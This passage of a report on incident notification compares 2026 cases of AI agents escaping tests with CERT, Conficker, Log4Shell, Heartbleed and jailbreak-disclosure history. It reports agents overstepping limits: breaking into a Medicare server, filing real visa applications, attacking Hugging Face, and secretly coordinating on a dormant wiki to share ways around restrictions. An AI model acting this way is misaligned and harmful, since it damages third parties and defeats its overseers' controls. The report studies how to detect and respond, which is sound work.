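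The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) reached a similar conclusion in its review of the case, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It judged the government's procedures well designed for malicious hacking but not for recognising a new kind of incident such as this. Officials were unsure how new it was, so they did not consider the wider policy questions early. From 11 September, people in the government knew that an OpenAI model had been inside a Medicare server, but the officials responsible for AI policy did not, which is a coordination failure in the strict sense.

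### OpenAI's explanation and the government's complaint

Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, made the breach public on 24 September at a press conference in New York. He said he had told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company took "way too long" to inform the government, and he called its method of doing so unacceptable, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). He objected that OpenAI had used a public mailbox when it could have contacted the government directly.

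The complaint about the mailbox is partly unfair, because Services Australia set up the address for outsiders to report security problems. But OpenAI had other ways to make sure the government read its email. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian, Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister for part of September, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that month and said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

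OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), calling the event a new kind of cyber incident. It said it had planned to finish investigating before sending the agencies a full account, and admitted that it should have passed on its early findings. At the hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had learned "that it is better to inform even with partial information". He added that it should have gone through "all the right channels", so that several parts of the government knew.

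The company has since promised to notify affected parties immediately and send them regular updates, according to Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. It is also searching the records of its agents' tests back to November 2025. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, using about 7,000 dedicated chips to process some 50 petabytes of data, and by early October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

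The government set up a taskforce, ordered the rapid review and sought advice on whether OpenAI had committed an offence that the government should refer to the federal police. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. At first it released only the recommendations, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) noted. PM&C has since published the findings, which criticise both OpenAI and the government. The review found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but described the company's later engagement as constructive. It also called for technical agencies to share information faster with the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

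PM&C wrote the review with Services Australia, the Coordinator and other agencies that had handled the incident, so they were partly judging their own work. The tabled emails are better evidence about the government's delays because officials wrote them before they knew anyone would examine them.

Press reports made the outcome sound firmer than it was. The third recommendation asks the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", but Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reported that Australia would require AI companies to report hacks. EconoTimes noted in *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) that the recommendations contained no reporting rule and no start date. The government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

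Anthropic also gave evidence on 6 October. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said that the company had looked for similar access to Australian government systems and found none. If it had found any, he said, it would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner". By then Anthropic had known for eight days about its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police and had not yet told the police. The tip was a much less serious matter than a break-in, and the nine-day delay was much shorter than the 29-day one, but it shows that a promise like Orr's is hard to keep.

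### The visa applications

The other government case from Anthropic involves the model that switched to the real US visa form when its practice copy failed to load. It filed one application on the State Department's website in May 2026 and 19 more in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). All 20 were incomplete, and the department had processed none of them when the matter came to light. The department said its systems were never compromised.

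Here too, Hoefer writes, the developer, Anthropic, reported the episode to the government. Anthropic had the only record that could explain the half-finished visa applications. An official looking at one would have had no reason to suspect an AI model, since many people presumably abandon the form partway through.

Less is public about the timing than in the Medicare case, and it is unclear when Anthropic found the applications or when it told the department. Anthropic published its account on 9 October, at least 131 days after the first application, counting from the last day of May, and at least 39 days after the last one. It may have told the department privately some time earlier.

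The harm was slight, but slow detection allowed the error to recur. The test went wrong once in May and, because nobody corrected it, nineteen more times in August. If Anthropic had examined the May run within a few weeks, it could have blocked the real website before the August runs began. The department could not have helped, because it had only one odd form among a great many.

The White House replied through its new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, which said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents to federal officials. So the government seems to have had no established channel for such reports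 when Anthropic wrote to it about the visa forms.

### The programming wiki

Outsiders can sometimes find the evidence themselves, as happened with DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki. The wiki was about 25 years old and had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. Starting in May 2026, OpenAI agents made roughly 17,000 edits to it under more than 3,700 names they had chosen. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes the episode, drawing on a reconstruction by Von Arx and colleagues of a group called the Nightingale Collective.

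The agents were doing timed research tasks on the web. OpenAI had given them read-only internet access and no approved way to communicate with each other. They got around this by using an old feature of the wiki that let them write to it. They shared answers to their tasks there, along with techniques for getting past the restrictions. One agent could use several names, so the number of names does not show how many agents there were.

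It is unclear who first noticed the edits, whether anyone wrote to the wiki's owner, or how quickly OpenAI answered the researchers. Some OpenAI staff had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May, but it is also unclear whether they had seen this site. The wiki case therefore adds nothing to the measurements of notification and receipt.

The agents had left their messages on a website, where outsiders could read them without asking OpenAI for transcripts. A site that gets hundreds of times as many edits in a few months as in the previous ten years is not hard to spot if somebody is looking. But nobody watches a dormant site, and its owner may not have opened the administrator's page for years. Outside researchers can also learn only so much from the evidence they find. Von Arx and colleagues could not determine whether the agents' tasks were part of training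 or evaluation, and only OpenAI could tell them.

OpenAI was probably the party that most needed a warning in this case. The wiki's owner had a lot of clutter to delete, but OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately and had found a shared place to pass on ways around the company's restrictions, as the agents also did in Artifactory before they attacked Hugging Face. If a message from an outsider in May or June had reached the people running the July tests, it would have given them another reason to be cautious. An outsider who finds something like this has to guess which company's agents are responsible, then find somebody there who will read the message and understand why it matters.

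### Finding someone to tell

Developers found the Medicare break-in and the visa applications by searching old records. A different incident prompted the Medicare search, so OpenAI found the break-in long after it could have helped to stop the agent. Ax Sharma, a researcher at the security company Manifold Security, told Coker that the main lesson was how long both OpenAI and the government took to detect the break-in. He said that a well-resourced AI company had failed to notice in real time that its own agent was probing someone else's system, so organisations with fewer resources should assume that they will miss such things too.

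A search of old records also produces many notices at once, and contact details for more than 100 organisations are hard to find. In July, Anthropic had trouble reaching one of the three organisations that its models had broken into. Large agencies usually publish a security address, but a hobby website may have only a dead email account. A national computer emergency team could help by passing messages on. For example, OpenAI could have written to the Australian Cyber Security Centre on the same day that it wrote to Services Australia, which would have made it much less likely that one unread mailbox would delay the whole response.

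### Early partial notice or late full notice

Waiting until the facts are clear has advantages. A first report is often wrong, and a recipient who gets several alarming messages and then several corrections will take the next one less seriously. Checking a notice also takes the recipient time. Services Australia spent four days, including an overnight shift, confirming a single flaw. If OpenAI had sent a hundred vague warnings in August, some agencies would have done the same work for nothing. OpenAI may also have needed weeks to establish the most reassuring part of the September email, that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

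But the Australian case suggests that the extra weeks achieved little. Services Australia still had to check the flaw itself, as it would have in August. OpenAI's account was also still incomplete after the wait. Bot Mutiny counted four affected government systems on 3 October, and three days later Information Age reported that OpenAI had confirmed at least five federal and state websites. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of site.

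The recipient also has its own evidence. If on 12 August OpenAI had sent only the name of the portal and the hour of the access, Services Australia could have checked its server logs for the early morning of 19 June. Many organisations delete detailed logs after a few weeks or months, so the longer a developer spends perfecting its account, the less the victim may be able to add.

The content of a partial notice therefore matters more than its length. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July was quick, but it contained no server addresses or account names, so it did not help OpenAI recognise its own agents. A useful first notice needs the system, the time, the type of access and the name of a person who will answer questions. It should also state plainly that an AI system acted without instructions, so the reader does not file it as a routine bug report. Everything else can follow in later messages,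 as OpenAI now promises.

Governments face the same choice when they pass a notice on. Services Australia told the national cyber centre four days after reading the email, on the day it confirmed the flaw. Like OpenAI, it understandably wanted to be sure first. If it had forwarded the email on 11 September with a note that the claim was unchecked, the cyber centre could have helped check it, and officials who deal with AI companies could have called OpenAI that afternoon.

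Early notice creates a problem with publicity, because more people know about a flaw before anyone has fixed it. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready. The two sides could have agreed on a date in one phone call, but that would have required contact before 22 September.

### What these cases cannot show

These cases are a poor sample because they are public only as a result of someone looking for them. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their records after an embarrassing incident and published some of what they found. A developer that has not searched has nothing to report, so it would look safer than either of them. The sample also omits cases that a victim noticed and fixed without publicity, and cases that a company found and chose not to disclose. The detection delays above therefore cannot be treated as typical, and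 the cases are very weak evidence of how often such incidents happen.

There is even less data on receipt delay. The Medicare figures exist because a senator could ask a minister for internal emails. OpenAI has sent notices to more than 100 organisations, but many are presumably private companies, and no parliament can make a private company table its emails. Some recipients may have read the notice within ten minutes, and others may never have read it. Developers' published incident lists would not show which, because a developer knows when it sent an email but not when somebody opened it.

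These cases also don't include a public body that received an early, partial notice and had to act on it. OpenAI's change of mind about partial information is sensible, but it is based on one bad experience with late notice. The company had sent most of its warnings by early October, and the organisations that received them know whether the later ones worked better.

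## The record of computer emergency response teams

Services Australia told the Australian Cyber Security Centre about the Medicare break-in four days after reading OpenAI's email. Centres like it descend from a single American team founded in 1988. Their older cases are useful here because some required thousands of organisations to act on the same warning at once, which has not yet happened with an AI incident.

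### The Morris worm and the first CERT

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It infected about 6,000 computers (Claims Journal, 2015), or about a tenth of the approximately 60,000 then on the internet (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory). The worm made so many copies of itself that many of the infected machines became too slow to use.

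Many sites disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the people writing the repairs. People passed on some fixes by long-distance phone call and hand-carried tape, according to Make Tech Easier, and most systems were clean by 8 November. CERIAS (2023), the security research centre at Purdue University, recalls that an earlier espionage case had heightened officials' concern about who was behind the worm. Reporters identified Morris within days, after a friend of his phoned the New York Times to say that the release was an accident and let slip Morris's initials.

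The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for much of the network. Communications of the ACM reports that six days after the worm, two officials wrote to DARPA's head to propose a team, staffed around the clock, to serve as a focal point in emergencies. On 14 November DARPA agreed with the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University to set up the team in Pittsburgh, and on 6 December it announced the Computer Emergency Response Team. APRICOT's 1997 conference slide *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center* gives the team's purpose as a focal point for the security concerns of internet users. DARPA had understood that skilled people were already available in 1988 but needed a known number to call.

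### What a CERT does with a report

When a report arrives at a published address, the analyst on duty opens a case and checks that the report contains enough to act on, such as the affected system, the time and some evidence. If nobody is on duty, receipt delay builds up, as it did with the Medicare email.

Analysts then triage the problem by deciding whether it is real, how bad it is and how many organisations it could affect. They often use a standard severity score from 0 to 10. The score measures the flaw but not how much a particular organisation depends on the faulty system, so a hospital and a hobby site may need to respond very differently to the same score.

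The CERT then looks for the owner. For a faulty program, this is whoever maintains it. For a hacked server, analysts look up who registered its domain name or network address and try to find someone there who will answer. If the owner is abroad, a CERT in that country can often help, because it knows the local companies and speaks the language.

The CERT warns other organisations that may have the same problem. It usually removes the victim's name and lists signs that they can search for in their own logs, such as server addresses and file names. If no fix exists yet, it may delay the warning until an agreed embargo ends.

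CERT analysts close a case when the owner has fixed the problem and the person who reported it knows about the fix, but they seldom find out whether everyone has installed it. In the United States, CISA can order civilian federal agencies to repair listed flaws and report their progress. Private companies can generally ignore its advice.

### The Conficker Working Group

The response to the Conficker worm shows the importance of the last of these steps. Microsoft released an urgent fix for a flaw in Windows on 23 October 2008, and the worm that exploited the flaw appeared on 21 November. It was designed to collect infected computers into a botnet, a network of machines that one person can control remotely. The best account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) commissioned. It draws on interviews with 15 members of the group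 that fought the worm, who also reviewed the draft, so it is more a candid self-assessment than an outside judgment.

Every day, each infected computer used a formula to generate 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author only had to register one of the names to reach every infected computer. Researchers worked out the formula, so they could calculate the names in advance, register them all first, and point them at a "sinkhole", a server that gave no instructions but recorded which machines contacted it. Encryption in the worm kept anyone but its author from sending it commands.

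No government ran the Conficker Working Group. A few researchers began by buying, one at a time, the domain names that the Conficker worm would contact for instructions. On 28 January 2009 the Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks malicious software, set up a mailing list, and the core members met in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February. They included Microsoft, an FBI representative, researchers from Georgia Tech and the companies that run domain endings such as .com and .info. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, also joined and waived its fees for the registrations, apparently for the first time. The group announced itself on 12 February, 83 days after the worm appeared. By then it had registered every name on the worm's list for the next ten days. The members found one another easily because most had worked together before, but the group missed some useful people. One researcher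 who joined more than a month late said that nobody had invited him.

The worm's author seems to have followed the group's work closely. A new version, released four days after the announcement, could receive updates without contacting a domain. The next version was set to generate 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 country-code domains from 1 April, which left the group less than three weeks to reach the operators. ICANN had never tried to contact them all in an emergency and used whatever contact details it had. Some operators said they needed a court order, and one accused ICANN of making threats, but the vast majority cooperated. ICANN later began collecting a named security contact for each operator.

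The larger list was less dangerous in one way. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 domain names, so a single missed name would have reached about 1% of the machines that day. With the older versions, one missed name could reach every machine, and in March the group failed to register two or three. These mistakes and an earlier upgrade allowed about a million computers to move to the new version. In April the author used direct connections between those computers to install fake antivirus software on them, which domain blocking could not prevent.

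Nearly everyone interviewed counted the blocking as a success because the malware's author never used the millions of machines still infected with the older versions for a large attack. That is plausible, but nobody knows what the author intended, and the author may have lost interest or been frightened by the publicity. ICANN's (2010) chronology of the containment cannot settle the question either, because someone working for ICANN's own security team wrote it.

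The group did much worse at cleaning the infected machines. A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers were still infected with older versions of it. The patch came out 29 days before the first infection, yet one security company estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. People with pirated copies of Windows were less likely to update them. Some versions of the worm also switched off automatic updates and blocked antivirus websites, and an infected USB stick could reinfect a cleaned machine.

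Nobody had taken on the job of cleaning up infected machines, which was not a central aim when the group formed. The sinkholes recorded the machines' network addresses, but only internet providers could match most of those addresses to customers, and members contacted providers through personal acquaintances. Providers had little to gain from calling thousands of customers about computers that seemed to work. Blocking may even have hindered the cleanup, because owners whose machines did no visible harm had no reason to fix them.

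The members were volunteers, many with unrelated full-time jobs, and several described burnout. By late March at least 300 people were on the mailing list, too many to make decisions, and some members suspected that the worm's author was reading it. The group had split into smaller teams in mid-March, which nearly all the interviewees thought was important, and some recommended that future groups do this sooner. Several said that the group gave the US government information and got little back. One described the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge".

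### The Log4Shell response

By 2021 the United States had a standing agency, CISA, to coordinate this kind of work. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component, maintained by volunteers, that programmers build into other software to record what it does. The flaw let an attacker take control of a computer by getting it to record a specially written message. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) is the most detailed official study of the response. The Board, a group of officials and industry experts created on President Biden's orders, had 90 days and no power to compel answers. Nearly 80 organisations and people gave it information, but nine organisations, including Apple and VMware, declined or did not reply.

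On 24 November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports the project. The email, sent to Apache's published security address, described the flaw and included a pointer to the faulty code, a working demonstration and screenshots. Apache judged an embargo impractical because so many people used Log4j. Its volunteers worked on the repair in public, as they do for other changes, and had a test version ready on 6 December, but issued no warning.

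On 9 December the engineer wrote again to say that people were discussing the flaw on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. The Board thought someone might have worked out the flaw from the test version, though it could not confirm this. Apache released the fix the next day, ahead of schedule, and CISA published a notice. By then one company had already seen a surge of scanning for vulnerable machines, less than two hours after the flaw became public. Many defenders first heard of the flaw on Twitter.

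Alibaba reported the flaw to China's industry ministry on 13 December, 19 days after telling Apache. Press reports said the ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for being slow to report. The Board could not verify the reason, but it worried that such a penalty would discourage researchers from reporting flaws to the people who can fix them.

The two cases compare as follows.

| Delay | Conficker | Log4Shell |
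|---|---|---|
| Detection | about a day | more than 8 years after the flaw entered the code |
| Attribution | author still unidentified when the study appeared | none, since everyone knew who maintained Log4j |
| Notification of the public | 1 day, by Microsoft | 15 days after Apache knew, through a leak |
| Receipt | not measured | not measured |
| Action: first general remedy | 83 days to block the domain names | 16 days from report to repair |
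| Action: last machine repaired | unfinished after a year | perhaps a decade or longer |

Finding the faulty component took far longer than writing the repair. Apache had no list of its users, and a company could be running Log4j inside a product it had bought without knowing it. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response, about 16 years of work for one person. Inventories of software components are meant to solve this problem, but none of the users the Board spoke to had found Log4j with one. By 28 December, researchers had reported three more flaws in the same version of Log4j. Each required another upgrade, so some teams had to start again several times.

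Defenders also received too much advice. Governments, vendors, journalists and strangers on Twitter issued overlapping warnings, and people struggled to find one they could safely act on. CISA helped by publishing a single list of affected products, which outside researchers kept adding to. The Federal Trade Commission warned that it would pursue companies that failed to protect consumers from the flaw. Anecdotal reports suggest that this warning drove many companies to act, although the commission had not coordinated it with CISA. The Board learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, but it also found that no one was collecting the reports that would show one.

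### What became of the Board

In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the members of all DHS advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating the Salt Typhoon hacks of telephone companies by attackers linked to China (The Record, *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*). According to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), one dismissed member said the Board had needed a few years to work out how to run an investigation, and a former member expected any successors to start almost from scratch. That May, a group of senators sent a letter asking DHS to re-establish the Board (Office of Senator Warner, 2025).

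By autumn 2026, members of Congress were proposing new bodies that would also cover AI. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a September bill by Senator Ed Markey for a five-member board that could subpoena witnesses, examine near misses and report without assigning legal fault. Subpoenas would improve on the old Board's voluntary interviews, particularly when one company holds nearly all the evidence. However, the bill covers agent-led hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, so the Hugging Face intrusion might not qualify. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes another proposal, which followed in November.

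### Sharing among members

The Conficker group formed after the worm appeared. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a permanent body through which companies in an industry exchange warnings during and between emergencies. The Space ISAC was founded in 2019 to share information about cyber threats to space systems, and now also deals with jamming, supply chains and space weather. Visner (2026), who chairs its board, told a House subcommittee in April that its members lead it and provide most of its money. This gives members a reason to trust it, but an organisation outside the industry may never receive its warnings.

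There is little measured evidence that computer emergency response teams speed up defence. The most useful figure comes from the Log4j review and concerns a similar body, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA works with technology companies. Its members gave CISA 17 threat analyses days before publishing them, and shared some material that they never published. Several days is a large gain when scanning begins within two hours, but the count comes from CISA, which runs the collaborative, and it does not show that anyone repaired a machine sooner.

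An outsider judging an ISAC would need to know what share of members contribute anything, how long a warning takes to reach the other members, and how many members act on it. An ISAC could log the first two fairly easily. The third is harder to measure because members would have to admit how slowly they install patches. A raw count of warnings could mislead, since defenders responding to Log4Shell received many warnings but too few that they trusted.

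### What carries over to AI incidents

The most useful part of the CERT model for AI incidents is a shared place to report, because a CERT can match two reports whose senders do not know of each other. If OpenAI had given a CERT the name of its Artifactory server after the takeover in early July, and Hugging Face had reported the same name from its own logs in time, an analyst might have connected the two reports before 20 July. But OpenAI would have had to report what it then regarded as an internal problem.

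A neutral data store like the Conficker group's would also be useful. Rival companies agreed to keep their sinkhole data at Georgia Tech, with rules about who could use it. AI developers could do the same with the network addresses and account names their agents use, which are much less sensitive than full transcripts. Defenders could also have trouble finding contacts, as ICANN did in March 2009, since no comparable directory covers police tip forms or hobby wikis.

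CERT procedures assume that attackers come from outside, so the victim is the natural source of information about an incident. When an AI agent breaks out of a test, the company that launched it is a better source, but that company may at first think it is the victim, as OpenAI did. A CERT would need to ask every AI developer that reports a break-in whether its own agents were running at the time. It would also have to distinguish agents from legitimate researchers. Defenders had a similar problem during Log4Shell, when they could not tell harmless scanning from attacks.

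The owner of the software is also harder to identify in an AI incident. Everyone knew who maintained Log4j, but Hugging Face did not know for a week whose model had attacked it. Once the owner of a hosted model is known, the remedy can be much faster than a software repair, because the company can stop its agents without asking millions of people to install anything. OpenAI began to do this within hours of its alert on 19 July. Stopping a run does not remove the model's tendency to escape, which may take retraining to change, and a CERT cannot distribute retraining as a patch. Flaws in the victim's own systems, such as the open Medicare portal, still need ordinary repairs, and the usual CERT procedure works for those.

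An open-weight model has no such switch. Its developer can publish a safer version, but people who have downloaded the old one can keep running it. Like the Conficker group, defenders could block the servers and accounts that the agents use, but the copies would stay on other people's machines. The group was still blocking domain names more than a year after the worm appeared. Its members began asking in February 2009 when they could stop, and they never got an answer.

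## Studies of vulnerability disclosure

When a CERT receives a report of a software flaw, there is usually no fix yet. Warning the public immediately would also alert attackers, but waiting leaves people running software that somebody already knows how to break into. Most security researchers and companies now follow a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes it later by agreement. Researchers have studied this process for about twenty years, so there is better data on its delays than on delays in responding to AI incidents.

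### From private report to publication

The person who finds a flaw first reports it to the software's maintainer, with enough detail to reproduce it. If nobody answers, or the flaw affects many companies' products, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon, the successor to the team that DARPA set up after the Morris worm. The coordinator finds a contact at each affected company, passes on the report and proposes a publication date. The period of secrecy before that date is called the embargo.

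During the embargo, the maintainers confirm the flaw, then write and test a repair. On the agreed day they release the repair with a warning, and the finder can publish the technical details. The flaw also receives a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. Users then have to install the repair, and the embargo does not speed up that step.

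Someone who finds a software flaw has no authority over the maintainer and can only threaten to publish it. A company that ships faulty software bears little of the cost when a customer gets hacked, and it can always find more urgent work. In 2000, CERT/CC therefore set a 45-day deadline, after which it publishes the flaw whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, chose 90 days when it started in 2014.

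Finders now usually disclose a vulnerability 90 days after reporting it to the vendor. If a patch appears sooner, they commonly wait about another 45 days before publishing details, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains. They wait because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the patched code, which may be how people on WeChat learned of Log4Shell.

### What disclosure does to patching and attacks

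Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors fixed flaws before and after publication. Once a flaw was public, the chance that its vendor would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of flaws that become public early, since publication was not random, but the effect is large and fits the vendors' incentives.

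Project Zero's own figures suggest that a deadline can work without publication. Between 2019 and 2021 it reported 376 flaws under the 90-day rule, and vendors fixed 93% of them. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 in 2018. However, the figures include no comparison group without a deadline, and most of these vendors were large companies with paid security teams.

Attackers respond to disclosure too. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that releasing a patch for a previously secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then declined. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone published them. These attacks lasted 312 days on average. After publication, the number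 of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

Most of the later attacks use a flaw that already has a patch, so the harm they do depends on how many people have installed it. This makes a rise on that scale a weaker argument for secrecy than it seems. The 312 days are also a reason not to keep a flaw secret for long, because somebody else may already be using it.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites use to encrypt traffic. It let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Grubb (2014) reconstructed the embargo for the Sydney Morning Herald in *Heartbleed disclosure timeline*. A Google researcher found the flaw in or before March 2014, and Google had written a patch by 21 March. Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April, at least 11 days after writing the patch. Cloudflare, which carries traffic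 for many websites, had repaired its systems by then, and Akamai, a similar company, did so on 4 April.

The Finnish security company Codenomicon independently found the same flaw in early April and told Finland's national cyber security centre, which contacted OpenSSL on 7 April. OpenSSL had planned to publish on 9 April, but two discoveries so close together suggested that others might know about the flaw, so it released the fix on the 7th.

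Amazon's cloud business, Yahoo, Twitter and Cisco were among the companies that had no warning. Finland's government knew a few days early because a Finnish company had told it, while most other governments seem to have found out when the public did. The US intelligence director's office denied a press report that the NSA had known for years, and said no part of the government knew before April. In Canada, an attacker took about 900 people's social insurance numbers from the tax agency's systems over six hours, before the agency closed its online services.

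In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric and colleagues (2014) scanned the internet to measure the response. They estimated that 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites initially had the flaw. Two days after the flaw became public, 11% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular still had it. They detected the first attack attempts within 22 hours of disclosure, so a large company that heard early had an advantage.

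Three weeks later the researchers ran an experiment, which few studies of disclosure have done. They divided the owners of about 150,000 computers that still had the flaw into two groups and emailed one group first. About 40% of the owners who received the email patched, compared with 27% of the others. Most recipients still did not patch in that time, but the difference between the groups is the best evidence that a direct notice shortens the action delay, even when the flaw has been in the news for weeks.

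### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in processor design, so chip makers, operating system developers and cloud companies had to work together to repair them. Google's Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about them on 1 June 2017. It would normally have published at the end of August, but Google agreed to extend the embargo to 9 January 2018. Other groups, including one at Graz University of Technology in Austria, found the flaws independently in the meantime.

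The embargo ended six days early. Linux developers write their code in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through an unusually large change without explaining why. The Register reported a serious Intel flaw on 2 January, and Google and the chip makers disclosed the details the next day, 216 days after the first private report.

Intel told members of Congress that it had not informed US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, before publication because it had no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told several large customers in advance, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. CERT/CC also learned of the flaws only at publication. Its first advisory told people to replace their processors, advice it soon withdrew and probably would not have given with a few days' notice.

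Smaller cloud companies had no notice either, and several of them set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, heard only in late December. Adding recipients makes a leak more likely, so the companies handling the disclosure had a reason to keep the list short. But they chose recipients mainly by commercial importance, which left out the public bodies that everyone else would turn to for advice.

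Intel's first update followed seven months of preparation but made some computers restart unexpectedly. On 22 January the company asked customers to stop installing it.

### Flaws in AI models

A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that the same jailbreak can work on different companies' models. The same inputs worked on 88% of test requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 66% to Google's PaLM 2, but only 2% to Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers told the companies about the attacks before publishing.

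Researchers who found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models had to tell each company separately, because no organization is responsible for receiving such reports for all of them. CVE numbers were designed for flaws in identifiable versions of a program, but a company can change a hosted model at any time without announcing a new version. Each company also has to make its own repair. It can add a filter or retrain the model, but this may only make the jailbreak less reliable without removing the weakness. There is then no clear date on which the flaw was fixed, so an embargo on publishing it has no obvious end.

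*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI models. Finders would fill in a standard report giving the model and version, the time, a description of the flaw, the developer's policy that it violates and an estimate of how often it occurs. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of problems such as harmful bias as well as security bugs, and would promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow the rules. A coordination centre would send each report to every developer and deployer it might concern.

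The protection matters because many companies' terms of service forbid the tests that reveal these flaws. An earlier paper by Longpre and colleagues, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), argued that the risk of losing an account discourages research even when nobody threatens a lawsuit. Copyright law can also hinder this research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety researchers from the ban on circumventing digital locks.

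A central channel has risks. It would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that thieves would value, and it would show developers how to get around their competitors' safeguards. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw, and a form that accepts reports of every unwanted answer could bury the serious ones. A coordinator could limit this by sending each developer only the reports it has reproduced on that developer's model, but it would need staff and access to do the testing.

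Little of the proposed system existed by late 2026. CERT/CC had shown that a traditional coordinator could help when it published a single notice in April 2025 on jailbreaks that affected several companies' services. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outside researchers for jailbreaks of their own models, but a researcher paid by one company has no duty to tell the others and may have agreed to keep the finding confidential. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) reports that in filings to NIST in March 2026, the defence company Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network were still asking for a database of AI flaws like the CVE list.

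A dispute in June 2026 showed the problems that can arise without a common process. On 12 June, the US government forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline over a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow and not universal. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes the two sides inventing rules as they went, without an agreed set of facts. Anthropic restored access on 30 June. An agreed severity scale and a neutral party to reproduce the jailbreak could have settled how broadly it worked, though not the policy question.

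### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic first made a Mythos model available to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Cisco, Cloudflare and at least one bank. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had a model as good at finding flaws. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The project resembles an embargo on a capability, and like the list for Meltdown, it gave the organisations included a head start.

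In the first month the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The flaws found there went through coordinated disclosure.

Coopersmith (2026) passed on the May figures to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

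| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

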